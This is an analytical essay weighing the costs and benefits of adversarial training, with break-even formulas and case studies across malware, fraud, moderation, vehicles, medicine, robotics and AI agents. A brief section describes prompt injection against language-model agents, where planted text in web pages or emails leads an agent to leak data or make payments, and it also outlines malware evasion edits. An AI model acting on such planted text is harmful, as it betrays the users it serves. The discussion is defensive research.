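Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies have no immediate need for robust models. They support this with a simple cost model, which Raff and colleagues published in 2025 with the same equations. Its inputs are:

- $p$, the share of all inputs that are attacks
- $A$, the accuracy of the standard model
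- $z$, the accuracy lost through robust training
- $c_n$ and $c_a$, the costs of an ordinary error and of a successful attack
- $D_R$, the extra cost of training the robust model

They assume that every attack on the standard model succeeds. Their text also assumes that every attack on the robust model fails, but their equation is less generous and lets it err on attacked inputs as often as on clean ones. Without the training premium, the two models cost the same when

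$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p = c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a p(1-A+z).$$

On each side, the first term is the cost of errors on ordinary inputs and the second is the cost of attacks. If both kinds of error cost the same, the equation reduces to $z = Ap$. If the standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it needs to be at least 94.05% accurate. Among 10,000 inputs, 100 of them attacks, the standard model makes 495 errors on ordinary inputs and lets all 100 attacks through, for a total of 595 errors. A robust model with 94.05% accuracy gets 5.95% of all 10,000 inputs wrong, which is also 595 errors.

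With the premium included, robust training pays if an error costs more than

$$\frac{D_R}{Ap - z}.$$

This result is right, but the equation before it has a sign error in both the preprint and the published version. It subtracts the losses caused by attacks on the robust model instead of adding them, so it counts them as gains.

The premium in this formula, $D_R$, is an amount per prediction. If robust training costs an extra $20,000 and the model will make a million predictions, $D_R$ is two cents. If 1% of inputs are attacks, accuracy is 95% and the loss is half a percentage point, an error would have to cost at least $4.44 for robust training to break even. If $z$ is larger than $Ap$ and all errors cost the same, robust training is never worth its cost, however expensive the errors are.

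Raff and colleagues also write that the benefit of a robust model is greatest when the standard model is least accurate. Their formula implies the opposite, because $Ap$ grows with $A$.

### When attacks also beat the robust model

No image classifier resists attacks as well as it handles clean data. Even the record CIFAR-10 model is 20 points less accurate under AutoAttack than on clean images. The break-even formula therefore needs a separate number, $R$, for accuracy under attack. If a successful attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary error, adversarial training saves $kpR$ per input and adds $(1-p)z$ in ordinary errors. The developer breaks even when

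$$z = \frac{kpR}{1-p}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p = \frac{z}{z+kR}.$$

In the example with 95% accuracy and a 1% attack share, an $R$ of 60% reduces the tolerable accuracy loss from 0.95 to 0.61 points, so the robust model needs at least 94.4% accuracy. If the loss is six points, the required attack share is 9.1% at $k$ = 1, 1.0% at $k$ = 10 and 0.1% at $k$ = 100.

The averages Bunzel compiled for published models show how much the balance of costs and benefits depends on the task. The last two columns show the formula's results for these averages.

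| Test | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy under attack | Attack share needed, $k$ = 1 | Attack share needed, $k$ = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, limit on total length | 3.5 | 76.4% | 4.4% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10, limit per pixel value | 7.6 | 53.4% | 12% | 0.14% |
| ImageNet, limit per pixel value | 8.5 | 46.7% | 15% | 0.18% |
| CIFAR-100, limit per pixel value | 17.5 | 32.1% | 35% | 0.54% |

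These losses are relative to standard networks of the same or a similar architecture, and a different baseline can change the break-even several-fold. The MeanSparse model that Bunzel ranks first on CIFAR-10 has 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best standard model, which gives a break-even of 7.3% at equal costs, but only 1.7 points below that of a much smaller standard network of the same family, which gives 2.3%. A company should use the model it would otherwise deploy as the baseline. Bunzel points out that published papers rarely give this comparison, although a two-point loss might be acceptable in return for protection and a ten-point loss might make a model unusable.

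In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) had already derived a similar break-even point for equal costs. They applied it to the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Adversarial training lowered that network's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, and they found the undefended network was the better choice when attacks made up less than about 17% of inputs.

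Their version also subtracts the attacks that the standard model already resists, so $R$ becomes the improvement in accuracy under attack. The correction is small for white-box attacks, which almost always beat a standard model, but it can be large for attackers with limited knowledge. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which such attackers succeeded at most 33% of the time. If adversarial training raised resistance from 67% to 85%, the improvement would be only 18 points. With a six-point loss of clean accuracy, the break-even at equal costs would rise to 25%.

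### Repeated attempts and changing attacks

The formula treats every attacked input as a separate event, but a fraudster whose first altered document fails can submit another. When attackers can retry, it is better to count each of their goals once and set $R$ to the chance that every attempt at that goal fails. If each attempt fails 60% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all attempts fail is 7.8% for five attempts and 0.6% for ten. The table shows the attack share needed to justify a six-point loss.

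| Cost of a successful attack, relative to an ordinary error | One attempt | Five attempts | Ten attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.1% | 44% | 91% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 7.2% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 9.0% |

Ten attempts offset a hundredfold difference in harm. Real attempts are not fully independent, so $R$ usually falls more slowly than this. But an attacker with a copy of the model can test attempts privately and submit only the one that works, so the developer's logs would show a single attempt.

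Attackers can also switch to a method for which $R$ may be close to zero, such as a sticker or a more visible change. If a third of them do, an $R$ of 60% falls to 40%, and the break-even at equal costs rises from 9% to 13%.

Some attackers will give up or choose another target when they meet a robust model. This is a benefit, but it lowers the measured attack share and so makes the defence look unnecessary. The right value of $p$ is therefore the attack share the developer would expect with the standard model.

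### The size of the training premium

Raff and colleagues write that robust training can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing as conventional training. The only paper they cite for this is by Mądry and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 training used seven search steps and so needed less than eight times as much. With ten steps, robust training of image models has been measured or counted at between four and nine times as much computing. The figure from Raff and colleagues is therefore at least ten times too high for training the same network on the same data.

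Much larger multiples occur when a developer also adds data or has to search for text. The record CIFAR-10 run took about 900 times as much computing as 100 epochs of standard training on the original images, because it used 100 times as many examples and nine times as much computing for each. Searching for damaging prompts for an 8-billion-parameter language model took about 150 times as much computing as a standard training step.

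The more predictions a model will make, the less the extra cost of training it robustly matters. Suppose an ordinary error costs a company $1, a successful attack costs it $100, 1% of inputs are attacks, and adversarial training has the usual six-point loss and an $R$ of 60%. Adversarial training then saves about 54 cents per prediction. Raff and colleagues put the cost of training a conventional model at between $40 and $100,000. If adversarial training takes nine times the computing, it adds $800,000 to the cost of the most expensive model, which the company recovers after 1.5 million predictions. If it takes 1,000 times the computing, the company needs 185 million predictions. For the $40 model, nine times the computing adds $320, less than an engineer's pay for a day's work on it. Staff may well be scarcer than computing, since Raff and colleagues cite a survey in which only 6 of 28 companies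 were ready to assign people to building robust models. A company that retrains its model quarterly pays the extra computing cost four times a year.

Cheaper hardware may reduce the cost. *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Meyers, Reza Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues, 2024) compared three Nvidia cards on small image datasets, using Google's rental prices from December 2023.

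| Card | Rental price per hour | Power | Memory bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V100 | $2.55 | 250 watts | 900 GB/s |
| P100 | $1.60 | 250 watts | 732 GB/s |
| L4 | $0.81 | 72 watts | 300 GB/s |

They conclude that the L4, which Nvidia sells for running finished models, costs 75% less than the V100, and that models on it withstand attacks for 20% longer. At the listed prices, the L4 is 68% cheaper per hour, but the saving per training run depends on how much longer it takes. If memory bandwidth limits the speed, the L4 takes three times as long, and the run costs only about 5% less and uses 14% less energy.

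The claim about robustness is also doubtful. The paper describes a defence that reduces input precision for the L4 but not for the other two cards, so the gain may not come from the hardware. The study didn't include adversarial training, so a developer should time a short adversarial training run on each card and compare the price per epoch.

### The grid of attacks and access

Raff and colleagues use their cost model to sort attacks by type and by how much the attacker knows. They group model theft with inversion, which means extracting training data or other information from a model.

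| | Black-box: can only query the model | Grey-box: knows some details | White-box: knows everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion and theft | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

They call an attack unrealistic if it is unlikely to happen without negligence, and impractical if it takes so much inside information that the effort is unreasonable. An attack is solvable if it could happen but other techniques deal with it well. For example, adding calibrated noise can limit what a model reveals about its training data. They consider a robust model an important defence only against realistic attacks. They filled in the grid using their own judgement of an average company's situation, so it is a starting point for discussion, not a measurement.

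Adversarial training addresses neither poisoning nor theft, so only the evasion row helps a developer decide whether to use it. The most debatable entry in that row is "impractical" for white-box attacks. Raff and colleagues reason that someone with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm. For instance, an intruder in a hospital's computers could change the diagnosis in a patient's record instead of altering the scan.

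They name two exceptions. A thief may have copied the model in an earlier break-in, or the company may ship the model to its customers, who can take the software apart. Many companies also build on published networks, which makes the details easier to guess. An attacker can then develop an attack on a similar network and transfer it to the target. Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues found in *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that even transferred attacks with only a few search steps can be worthwhile, although researchers had dismissed them as irrelevant in practice. They also found that a rational defender would hide as much of the system as possible. Secrecy costs little, but a developer should still measure $R$ against a white-box attacker.

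### Cheaper controls around the model

Raff and colleagues argue that changing the system around a model is often cheaper than making the model robust. For evasion, they recommend:

- requiring a credit card or an access key before anyone can use the model
- adding hand-written rules that are hard to get around
- retraining regularly, so that an attack prepared for the old model may fail on the new one
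- checking a random sample of predictions carefully
- looking for customers whose behaviour doesn't fit their stated purpose

Raff and colleagues describe a case in which a Chinese government tax office used face recognition to approve invoices. Fraudsters passed the check with stolen photographs and deepfakes and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues recommend registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key. Adversarial training against small pixel changes would probably have helped little, because the fraudsters used convincing pictures of other people instead of slightly altered ones. In another case, attackers copied part of a commercial spam filter and found messages that fooled the copy, but the product had other detection methods that the attack didn't affect.

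Random checks also help developers estimate $p$, the number they are least likely to know. If a company checks 300 random inputs and finds no attack, it can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than 1% of inputs, which is roughly the break-even rate for the usual example at $k$ = 10. At $k$ = 100, it would need to check about 3,000 inputs. The estimate is valid only if the checkers can recognise an attack, and it is weak evidence of the rate next month.

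A control that catches many attacks can make adversarial training counterproductive. Suppose a company receives 100,000 inputs, of which 500 are attacks, and a successful attack does as much harm as 100 ordinary errors. The standard model is 95% accurate, while the robust one is 89% accurate and resists 60% of attacks. The company can also add a control that catches 90% of attacks. The table expresses harm as a number of ordinary errors and leaves out the cost of the control.

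| Defence | Ordinary errors | Successful attacks | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4,975 | 50,000 | 54,975 |
| Adversarial training | 10,945 | 20,000 | 30,945 |
| Control | 4,975 | 5,000 | 9,975 |
| Both | 10,945 | 2,000 | 12,945 |

Adversarial training is much better than no defence, but adding it to the control raises the total cost. Only 50 attacks get past the control, too few to justify the 5,970 extra errors that adversarial training causes. If the control caught only half of the attacks, using both defences would give the lowest total cost, 20,945 compared with 29,975 for the control alone. In this example, adversarial training is worth adding if the control catches less than about 80% of attacks.

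Raff and colleagues acknowledge that controls create work and inconvenience, but they don't measure the costs, so their claim that controls are cheaper is plausible but unproven. The cost of human review grows with traffic. A reviewer who earns $30 an hour and spends one minute on each input costs 50 cents per input, or $50,000 for all 100,000. If an ordinary error costs $1, the attacks would also cost an undefended company $50,000 in total. Reviewing only the riskiest 5% of inputs would cost $2,500, which could be well worth the money if most of the attacks fall within that 5%.

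A limit on attempts costs almost nothing to run. In the earlier table, reducing the number of attempts from ten to one lowers the break-even for adversarial training from 9% to 0.1% at $k$ = 100. The limit therefore makes adversarial training more useful, whereas a filter that catches most attacks makes it less useful. Limits are weaker if the attacker can open new accounts cheaply or test attacks on a copy.

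### Whether attacks will stay rare

The case against robust models depends heavily on attacks being rare. Raff and colleagues looked for malicious attacks outside laboratories and found few. Several of their eight case studies describe experiments by researchers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a successful evasion attack may leave no trace. Attack rates can also change once a system becomes worth attacking.

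Samsinger and colleagues make the best argument against relying on today's rate. They treat the attack share as the attacker's choice. If a success earns him $g$, a failure costs him $f$, and each attempt costs $o$ to prepare, attacking is profitable whenever his success rate is above

$$\frac{o+f}{g+f}.$$

If an attacker stands to gain $100, spends 10 cents on preparation and faces no penalty for failure, an attack is worthwhile when its chance of success exceeds 0.1%. A robust model that stops 60% of attacks, or even 99%, would not deter the attacker. Samsinger and colleagues conclude that a rational attacker always attacks when failure costs almost nothing.

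Preparation is indeed cheap, since an attack that occupies a V100 for a full second costs 0.07 cents at the prices above. Meyers and colleagues compared the two sides' computing time with a score that divides the time needed to train on one image by the expected time before an attack makes the model fail. They would reject a model as broken if its score exceeds 1. In their tests, training on an image often took longer than attacking one. The attack needed only 100 images to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing, while training needed many thousands. In his doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Meyers (2025) adds that attackers can often generate adversarial examples in linear time, so doubling the size of the job only doubles the time. He concludes that attackers have a computational advantage.

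The score is useful for discarding weak designs early, but a poor guide to whether a defence is worthwhile. If a defence makes training take eight times as long, the score gets worse unless attacks take more than eight times as long, even if the model now stops most of them. A developer trains once for all later predictions, whereas an attacker must spend time on each attack and cares about what they gain from it. The tests also used only one fast attack and one network design.

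A penalty for failure changes the attacker's decision far more than computing costs do. If a failed attempt costs the attacker $100, perhaps because he loses a deposit, the success rate he needs to profit in the example rises to just over 50%. He would still attack the standard model, which he always beats, but not the robust model, which he beats 40% of the time. Neither the penalty nor the robust model would deter him alone. Once the attacks stop, the developer may want to return to the more accurate standard model, which would make attacking profitable again. The stable outcome in the game of Samsinger and colleagues is a mixture. In this example, the developer could use the standard model for one input in six, chosen at random, and recover one of the six lost points of accuracy before attacks became profitable. In practice, few developers know an attacker's gains and losses well enough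 to set such a mixture.

The same game also offers some support for Raff and colleagues. An attacker controls only a limited share of a system's inputs, and Samsinger and colleagues suggest that this limit may matter more than anything else in practice. If the limit is below the break-even attack rate, the standard model is the better choice whatever the attacker does. A developer who can't predict the attack rate can use the limit instead. Suppose at most 2% of inputs come from people who could gain from an error. With a six-point loss and an $R$ of 60%, adversarial training can be worthwhile only if a successful attack does at least 4.9 times as much harm as an ordinary error.

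## Which deployment settings stand to gain most?

Malware detection stands to gain most from adversarial training. Attackers profit from getting past a detector and can revise a file and try again, and developers can list many of the changes that leave a program working. Payment fraud detection comes close, mainly because robust tree models have such small drawbacks. The case is weakest for medical scans, road signs and a company's own forecasts, where attackers rarely have both a motive and access, and where lower accuracy on ordinary inputs does harm every day.

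Five questions separate these settings:

1. Does anyone profit when the model errs?
2. Can that person control the input and try again after a failure?
3. Can the developer state the changes to expect, so that training covers them?
4. How much harm does an error do?
5. Would a cheaper control stop the same attack?

Motive, retries and harm determine the inputs to the break-even formula. The ability to state the changes an attacker can make matters because, without it, robust accuracy measured in a test is a poor guide to how the model will perform against real attackers.

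### Malware and changes that keep a program working

Many malware detectors examine a program file without running it. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) points out that these detectors face a live adversary, the malware's author, but that attacks on images don't carry over easily to programs. Unlike changing pixels in a photograph, changing one arbitrary byte in a program will often stop it from working. The perturbation set therefore has to be a list of edits that preserve what the program does. It also has no natural size limit, because people don't look at the bytes of a file. For photographs, a limit of 8 per pixel value serves as a proxy for changes that people wouldn't notice.

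The edits available to an attacker affect what a robust detector looks like. Many detectors for Android phones describe an app by thousands of yes-or-no features, such as whether it can send text messages. An attacker can usually add a feature by inserting unused code, but removing one may break the malware. Suppose a linear detector raises an alarm when the score is above zero, and a malicious app has features worth +2 and +1. If the attacker adds three features that are typical of harmless apps, with weights of −1.5, −1 and −1, the score falls from 3 to −0.5 and the app passes. Adding features can't lower the score if no weight is negative, but then the detector can't count any feature as evidence that an app is harmless.

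Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed study of Windows programs in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*. They started with MalConv, a neural network that reads up to 2 MB of a program's raw bytes. When set to flag only 0.1% of harmless programs, it detected 96.1% of malware. They attacked it with three kinds of edit: moving code within the file, replacing instructions with equivalent ones, and adding bytes that never run. The attacker had full knowledge of the network and up to 200 rounds of search for each file.

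| Kind of edit | Attack success, standard training | Attack success after training on this edit | Unaltered malware then detected | Attack success after training on all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moved code | 90% | 9% | 94.6% | 14% |
| Replaced instructions | 26% | 7% | 95.2% | 13% |
| Added bytes | 84% | 30% | 90.1% | 21% |

The network trained on all three edits detected 91.2% of unaltered malware. Every network flags the same share of harmless programs, so they can be compared by how much malware they miss. Training on all three edits lowers detection of unaltered malware by 4.9 points and raises detection of malware with moved code by 76 points, so the network catches more malware overall once attackers move code in about 6% of their files. Training on moved code alone lowers that threshold to about 2%, but attackers could switch to adding bytes, which still worked about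 65% of the time against networks trained that way.

Training on edits found by search lowered the attack's success from 90% to 13%, whereas training on randomly moved code, with a similar amount of work per file, lowered it only to 78%. Training on larger edits can also harm detection. Training on files with up to 1% of added bytes gave some protection against additions of up to 5%, but when Lucas and colleagues included the larger additions in training, detection of unaltered malware fell to 17%.

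Most of the time in this training goes to editing programs, so the pass counts for image networks don't apply. A full search for replacement instructions took 4,424 seconds per program on average, and one pass through the training data needs 220,000 altered programs, which would take one worker process 31 years. Lucas and colleagues limited the search to ten rounds, removed slow code and spread the work over more than 140 workers, which cut the time to between one and ten days. The models lost little protection. A single round of search took 28 seconds and reduced the success rate of moved code to 30%, while ten rounds took 101 seconds and reduced it to 9%.

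*Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* describes a later method that trains detectors on altered files that no longer have to run, so nobody needs to check that the edits preserve the program. The paper reports detectors that were on average 54% more robust and 7% more accurate than those of earlier work, with 91% less computation. If independent tests confirm this, edits that preserve the program will be necessary for testing a detector but not always for training it.

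Lucas and colleagues tested only 100 malicious programs, so an attack success rate of 9% has a standard error of about three points. All were 32-bit programs whose code wasn't compressed or encrypted. The network trained on all three kinds resisted 49% of attacks that used a collection of edits not covered in training, compared with 23% for the original network. This is a useful gain, but it falls far short of the protection reported in the table.

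### Android detectors and new kinds of edit

Early attempts at adversarial training on Android achieved very little. *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes one that lowered misclassification only from 73% to 67%. Even so, *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested four defences and found that, of those borrowed from image classification, only adversarial training worked well.

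More recent studies explain why results vary so much. Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, trained linear models, decision trees and neural networks on two collections of apps. They tested the models against two attacks that produce working apps, one using full knowledge of the detector and the other using none.

A neural network trained against the attack with full knowledge of the detector resisted that attack 63.6% of the time, but the attack without such knowledge only 0.3% of the time. Training on unrealistic changes to the feature list, which might not correspond to any working app, gave more even protection, with the network resisting the two attacks 59.3% and 48.4% of the time, respectively. Bostani and colleagues found that training against the attack without knowledge of the detector often worked better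 when the app descriptions were short and dense. A developer who trains only against the best-informed attacker may therefore leave the detector open to a less informed one.

They also recommend subtracting the robustness that the standard model already has, because some attacks fail anyway. Their measure is

$$\frac{R_h - R_v}{100 - R_v}\times 100,$$

where $R_h$ and $R_v$ are the robust accuracies of the hardened and the standard model. If the standard model resists 40% of attacks and the hardened one 70%, training has achieved half of the possible improvement.

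The drop in performance on unaltered apps depended strongly on the type of model. Bostani and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware found and the share of alarms that are correct. With the largest training changes, a linear model's score fell from 86.1 to 72.6, while the neural network's stayed at around 89 in all the comparable tests.

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) found similar differences. They hardened seven Android malware detectors over 15 rounds against an attack that learns which pieces of harmless code to add. Afterwards, this attack succeeded 9.9% of the time on average, and a second attack, not used in training, succeeded 16.3% of the time. When they trained against the second attack instead, the first still succeeded 62.4% of the time, probably because the second keeps choosing the same few additions.

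Across the seven detectors, the F1 score in the first month of use fell from 80.4 to 74.8. A random forest's score fell only from 83.3 to 81.8, and neither attack then succeeded more than 4% of the time. One linear detector's score fell from 78.7 to 60.8. Choosing a flexible model may therefore preserve more accuracy than refining the training in any way.

The most important result for deployment is that training protected the detectors against the code additions it included and very little else. McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors with half of the available additions. An attacker with the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one with the full set succeeded 91.3% of the time. The developer therefore has to keep updating the training as attackers find new additions.

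Malware detectors need regular updates anyway, because malware and ordinary apps change. The next table compares five ways of maintaining a detector over three years. Each monthly update used 400 newly labelled apps.

| Maintenance | F1 over three years | Success of an attacker with a fixed strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Ordinary monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Adversarial training once | 29.5 | 0.1% |
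| Adversarial training once, then ordinary updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Monthly updates that include attacked apps | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Ordinary updates gradually undo the protection, but updates that include attacked apps preserve it with almost no loss in F1. The table is good evidence for how to schedule retraining, but the very low success rates in its last column are too optimistic because this attacker never adapted to the hardened detector. An attacker who did adapt succeeded 9.9% of the time in the earlier test.

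### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Most of this research assumes a sophisticated attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues, working with people from industry, argued that "real attackers don't compute gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they couldn't identify anyone who had used gradients to build a real attack.

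The argument against robust optimisation is strongest for intrusion detection, where a model looks for break-ins in network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that outsiders can't see such a model's gradients and that these systems aren't designed to answer outsiders' queries. The features also depend on each other. Adding packets to a connection raises the total number of bytes, so an attack that increases only the packet count produces feature values that no real traffic could have. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient attacks require substantial resources and bring little benefit in this field. It identifies simple changes that require no knowledge of the model as the most practical attack.

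But attackers can search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the most effective. Malware authors could do something similar by checking which versions of a file an antivirus product flags. The absence of gradients is therefore a reason to change the attacks used in training, but it doesn't rule out attempts to evade detection. The results of Bostani and colleagues show how much the choice of attack matters.

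Some documented attacks also carry less risk than they appear to. Raff and colleagues took most of their case studies from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning that the research organisation MITRE maintains. In some cases, a real attacker would not have achieved their goal. In others, academics attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who would want to do the same. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) adds that attackers can use methods other than adversarial examples. A security company can judge its risk better from a log of the files that got past its own detector than from any catalogue of attacks.

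### Spam and payment fraud

Fraudsters have an obvious motive to evade detection and can try again with another card or account. The developer can also specify many of the changes to expect, because each column in a table of payments has a meaning. A fraudster can split a €900 payment into smaller ones and let a three-day-old account sit for a month before using it, but he can't make the account younger. The perturbation set would then contain amounts from €0 to €900 and account ages from 3 to 33 days. A rule that flags accounts younger than seven days fails under these changes. A 60-day threshold holds, but it also flags more honest new customers. Waiting delays the fraud, so even a change the fraudster can make has a drawback for him.

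Robust tree models suit this kind of data. In card-payment tests by Gerlach and colleagues, one robust forest was far harder to fool than an ordinary one and lost no clean accuracy, so the break-even attack share is close to zero. The tests used a single fraud dataset and treated attackers and honest customers alike, so a bank should repeat them with limits that reflect what its own fraudsters can do. It should also keep its limits on repeated attempts and its checks on large payments, which protect against fraud that no model recognises.

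Spammers have the same motive as fraudsters and can send millions of messages, but the set of changes to defend against is harder to specify because they can rewrite a message completely. Howe and colleagues used adversarial training to make spam classifiers much harder to fool with inserted tokens. Their result is promising for defending against short inserted strings, but it is weak evidence that the method would work against rewritten messages. Errors do less harm than in fraud detection because one more spam message matters little, although blocking a job offer may do a lot of harm. Sender checks and sending limits work regardless of what a message says, so they should come before adversarial training.

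### Face recognition and content moderation

People who want to pass as someone else have a strong motive to deceive a face recognition system, but little reason to limit themselves to small pixel changes. The fraudsters who deceived the Chinese tax office, for example, used convincing pictures of other people. Checking that there is a live person in front of the camera, rather than a picture, addresses this kind of fraud directly.

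Adversarial training is more relevant if an attacker can submit image files instead of standing in front of a camera. A company that accepts uploaded passport photographs, for instance, gives the attacker control of every pixel. Even there, the company should limit attempts per account before turning to adversarial training.

Attackers have much more freedom in content moderation. Someone uploading a forbidden picture can crop, mirror, caption or compress it, as long as viewers still see what he wants them to see. These edits are easy to list, but the usual perturbation set doesn't contain them. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel changes a pixel at the border between black and white by 255, far beyond a limit of 8. A useful perturbation set would therefore combine common edits with small pixel changes.

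Forbidden pictures are also rare, so a loss of clean accuracy causes many ordinary errors for each disguised image stopped. Suppose a service receives a million images, including 500 forbidden ones that uploaders have disguised. With the average accuracies that Bunzel reported for ImageNet, adversarial training would cause about 85,000 more ordinary errors and stop about 230 disguised images. It would be worthwhile only if missing a disguised image did over 360 times as much harm as an ordinary error. A real service could do better by adjusting its alarm threshold or sending doubtful images to a reviewer.

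Robust training is easier to justify for content moderation if a company uses one robust encoder, such as the CLIP encoder of Schlarmann and colleagues, for many filters, because this spreads the training cost. It also helps to match uploads against a database of known forbidden images, so that the classifier only has to handle new ones. It is unclear whether a robust encoder would then catch enough additional images, but a service could test this on its own traffic.

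### Road vehicles

Few people would profit from putting a sticker on a road sign to fool a sign-recognition model, and anyone who wants to cause a crash has simpler means, such as removing the sign. Physical attacks are also hard to test. The best-known attacks on sign recognition are demonstrations by researchers.

Robust training probably does more harm than good in reading road signs if attacks are rare, even though an error can be fatal. A misread stop sign is equally dangerous whether a sticker or low sun caused the mistake, so an attack does little more harm than an ordinary error. Suppose one sign in a million is altered, and robust training resists 60% of these alterations but lowers clean accuracy by one percentage point. For robust training to break even, misreading an altered sign would have to do almost 17,000 times as much harm as misreading an ordinary one. An attacker who chooses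 the most dangerous sign and moment could raise the ratio, but is unlikely to raise it that far.

Weather is the more common problem, and adversarially trained networks performed much worse in fog than a standard one in the test by Croce and colleagues. A vehicle can also compare several camera frames, use other sensors and look up the speed limit on a map, so it doesn't depend on a single image.

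### Medical imaging

An attacker who wanted to alter a medical scan, for example to support a false insurance claim, would usually need inside access, because scans usually pass from the hospital's scanner to its own computers. With that access, the attacker could change the written diagnosis instead. Signed files and access controls protect both the scan and the record.

In medical screening, lost accuracy affects patients directly. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. If robust training lowers accuracy by five percentage points for both the healthy and the sick, the model misses five more patients and raises 495 more false alarms. To be worthwhile, robust training would have to prevent comparable harm from attacks on the same 10,000 people's scans.

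Differences between hospitals are a more plausible reason than attacks for using robust optimisation in medical imaging. Scanners and patients vary, so a model may do badly at one hospital even if it performs well on average. Balanced sampling or group DRO suits this problem, provided the training data include scans from similar hospitals. Attacks are a more plausible concern when a supplier lets outsiders upload scans over the internet, because attackers then have as much control over the input as those who upload passport photographs.

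### Robots and other control systems

Robust optimisation can also help where there is no attacker. A controller for a robot usually learns in a simulation, and the real robot will be slightly heavier, its joints stiffer or its sensors less accurate. Robust reinforcement learning puts those differences into the training objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{e \in E}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big].$$

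Here $\theta$ stands for the controller's parameters, $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$, and $E$ is the set of conditions the robot might meet. The minimum replaces the maximum of earlier formulas because the controller collects rewards instead of losses.

One common method trains a second program as an opponent, which may push the simulated robot or falsify its sensor readings within set limits. Training alternates between the two:

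1. Fix the opponent and improve the controller until it earns more reward.
2. Fix the controller and improve the opponent until the controller earns less.
3. Repeat, and save the controller that does best against opponents from all rounds.

Designers need to set the opponent's limits carefully. If the opponent can knock the robot over at any moment, the controller may learn that standing still is safest.

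Engineers can often state $E$ precisely because they know the tolerances of their parts, which is a great advantage over malware and language. It is also easy to see how much protection reduces performance. Suppose a delivery robot must be able to stop within two metres. It can travel at up to 4.9 metres per second on a floor with normal friction (a coefficient of 0.6), but only 3.4 on a wet floor (0.3). A robust controller that can't tell the two floors apart must always use the lower speed, so trips on dry floors take about 40% longer. If the floor is wet on one day in a hundred, a sensor that detects water may be far more useful than robust training.

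Simpler alternatives to robust training include training on randomly varied friction and weight, or adding a separate rule that limits the robot's speed near people. Random variation prepares a controller for typical differences but may rarely produce the dangerous combination that an opponent would look for. Robust training therefore seems most useful for machines with known tolerances and serious failures. A developer should test both training methods on the physical machine, because a controller can exploit errors in the simulation.

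### Language-model agents

Attackers have many advantages against agents that read web pages and emails. They can profit from stolen data or payments, plant text with almost no effort and keep revising it. Developers can't specify a perturbation set, because the attacker may write anything. Adversarial training still helps, but AdvSim2Real reported a small gain.

A model developer can spread the cost of adversarial training over all its customers, and an attack that works on one of them may work on many. A company that rents the model usually can't retrain it, so its best protection is to limit what an agent running on the model may do. An agent that can only read invoices does far less harm when an attack succeeds than one that can also pay them. If the agent does need to make payments, a person can confirm each one in a few seconds.

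### Internal analytics

A model that forecasts a shop's sales from the shop's own records has almost no attackers. If none of its inputs are attacked, any clean accuracy lost to robust optimisation is wasted, even if the training takes little compute. Checks for missing values, duplicate records and sudden changes catch the errors that are likely to occur.

People inside a company can also have a motive to manipulate the data. A regional manager whose bonus depends on beating the forecast might delay entering orders to keep the forecast low. Such delays change the data over months and may affect both training and prediction, so small changes to single inputs are a poor model of them. Comparing order dates with delivery dates would expose the manipulation with less effort.

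### What companies do

Companies have been slow to prepare for these attacks. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) reports their main finding that most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. It also describes interviews by Boenisch and colleagues with 72 practitioners, who had little awareness of security and privacy threats and put functionality first.

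Most of the 28 organisations were sensitive to security and none were start-ups, so companies in general may have been even less prepared. The interviews took place before the recent attacks on language-model agents, and awareness has probably risen since. A more lasting obstacle is that many companies don't control how their models are trained. Ten of the 28 used machine learning as a hosted service, and only two built their systems from scratch. Companies without that control need to know whether their supplier has tested the model against suitable attacks.

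### What official texts ask for

Official texts ask developers to consider evasion attacks, but none of the three main ones requires adversarial training.

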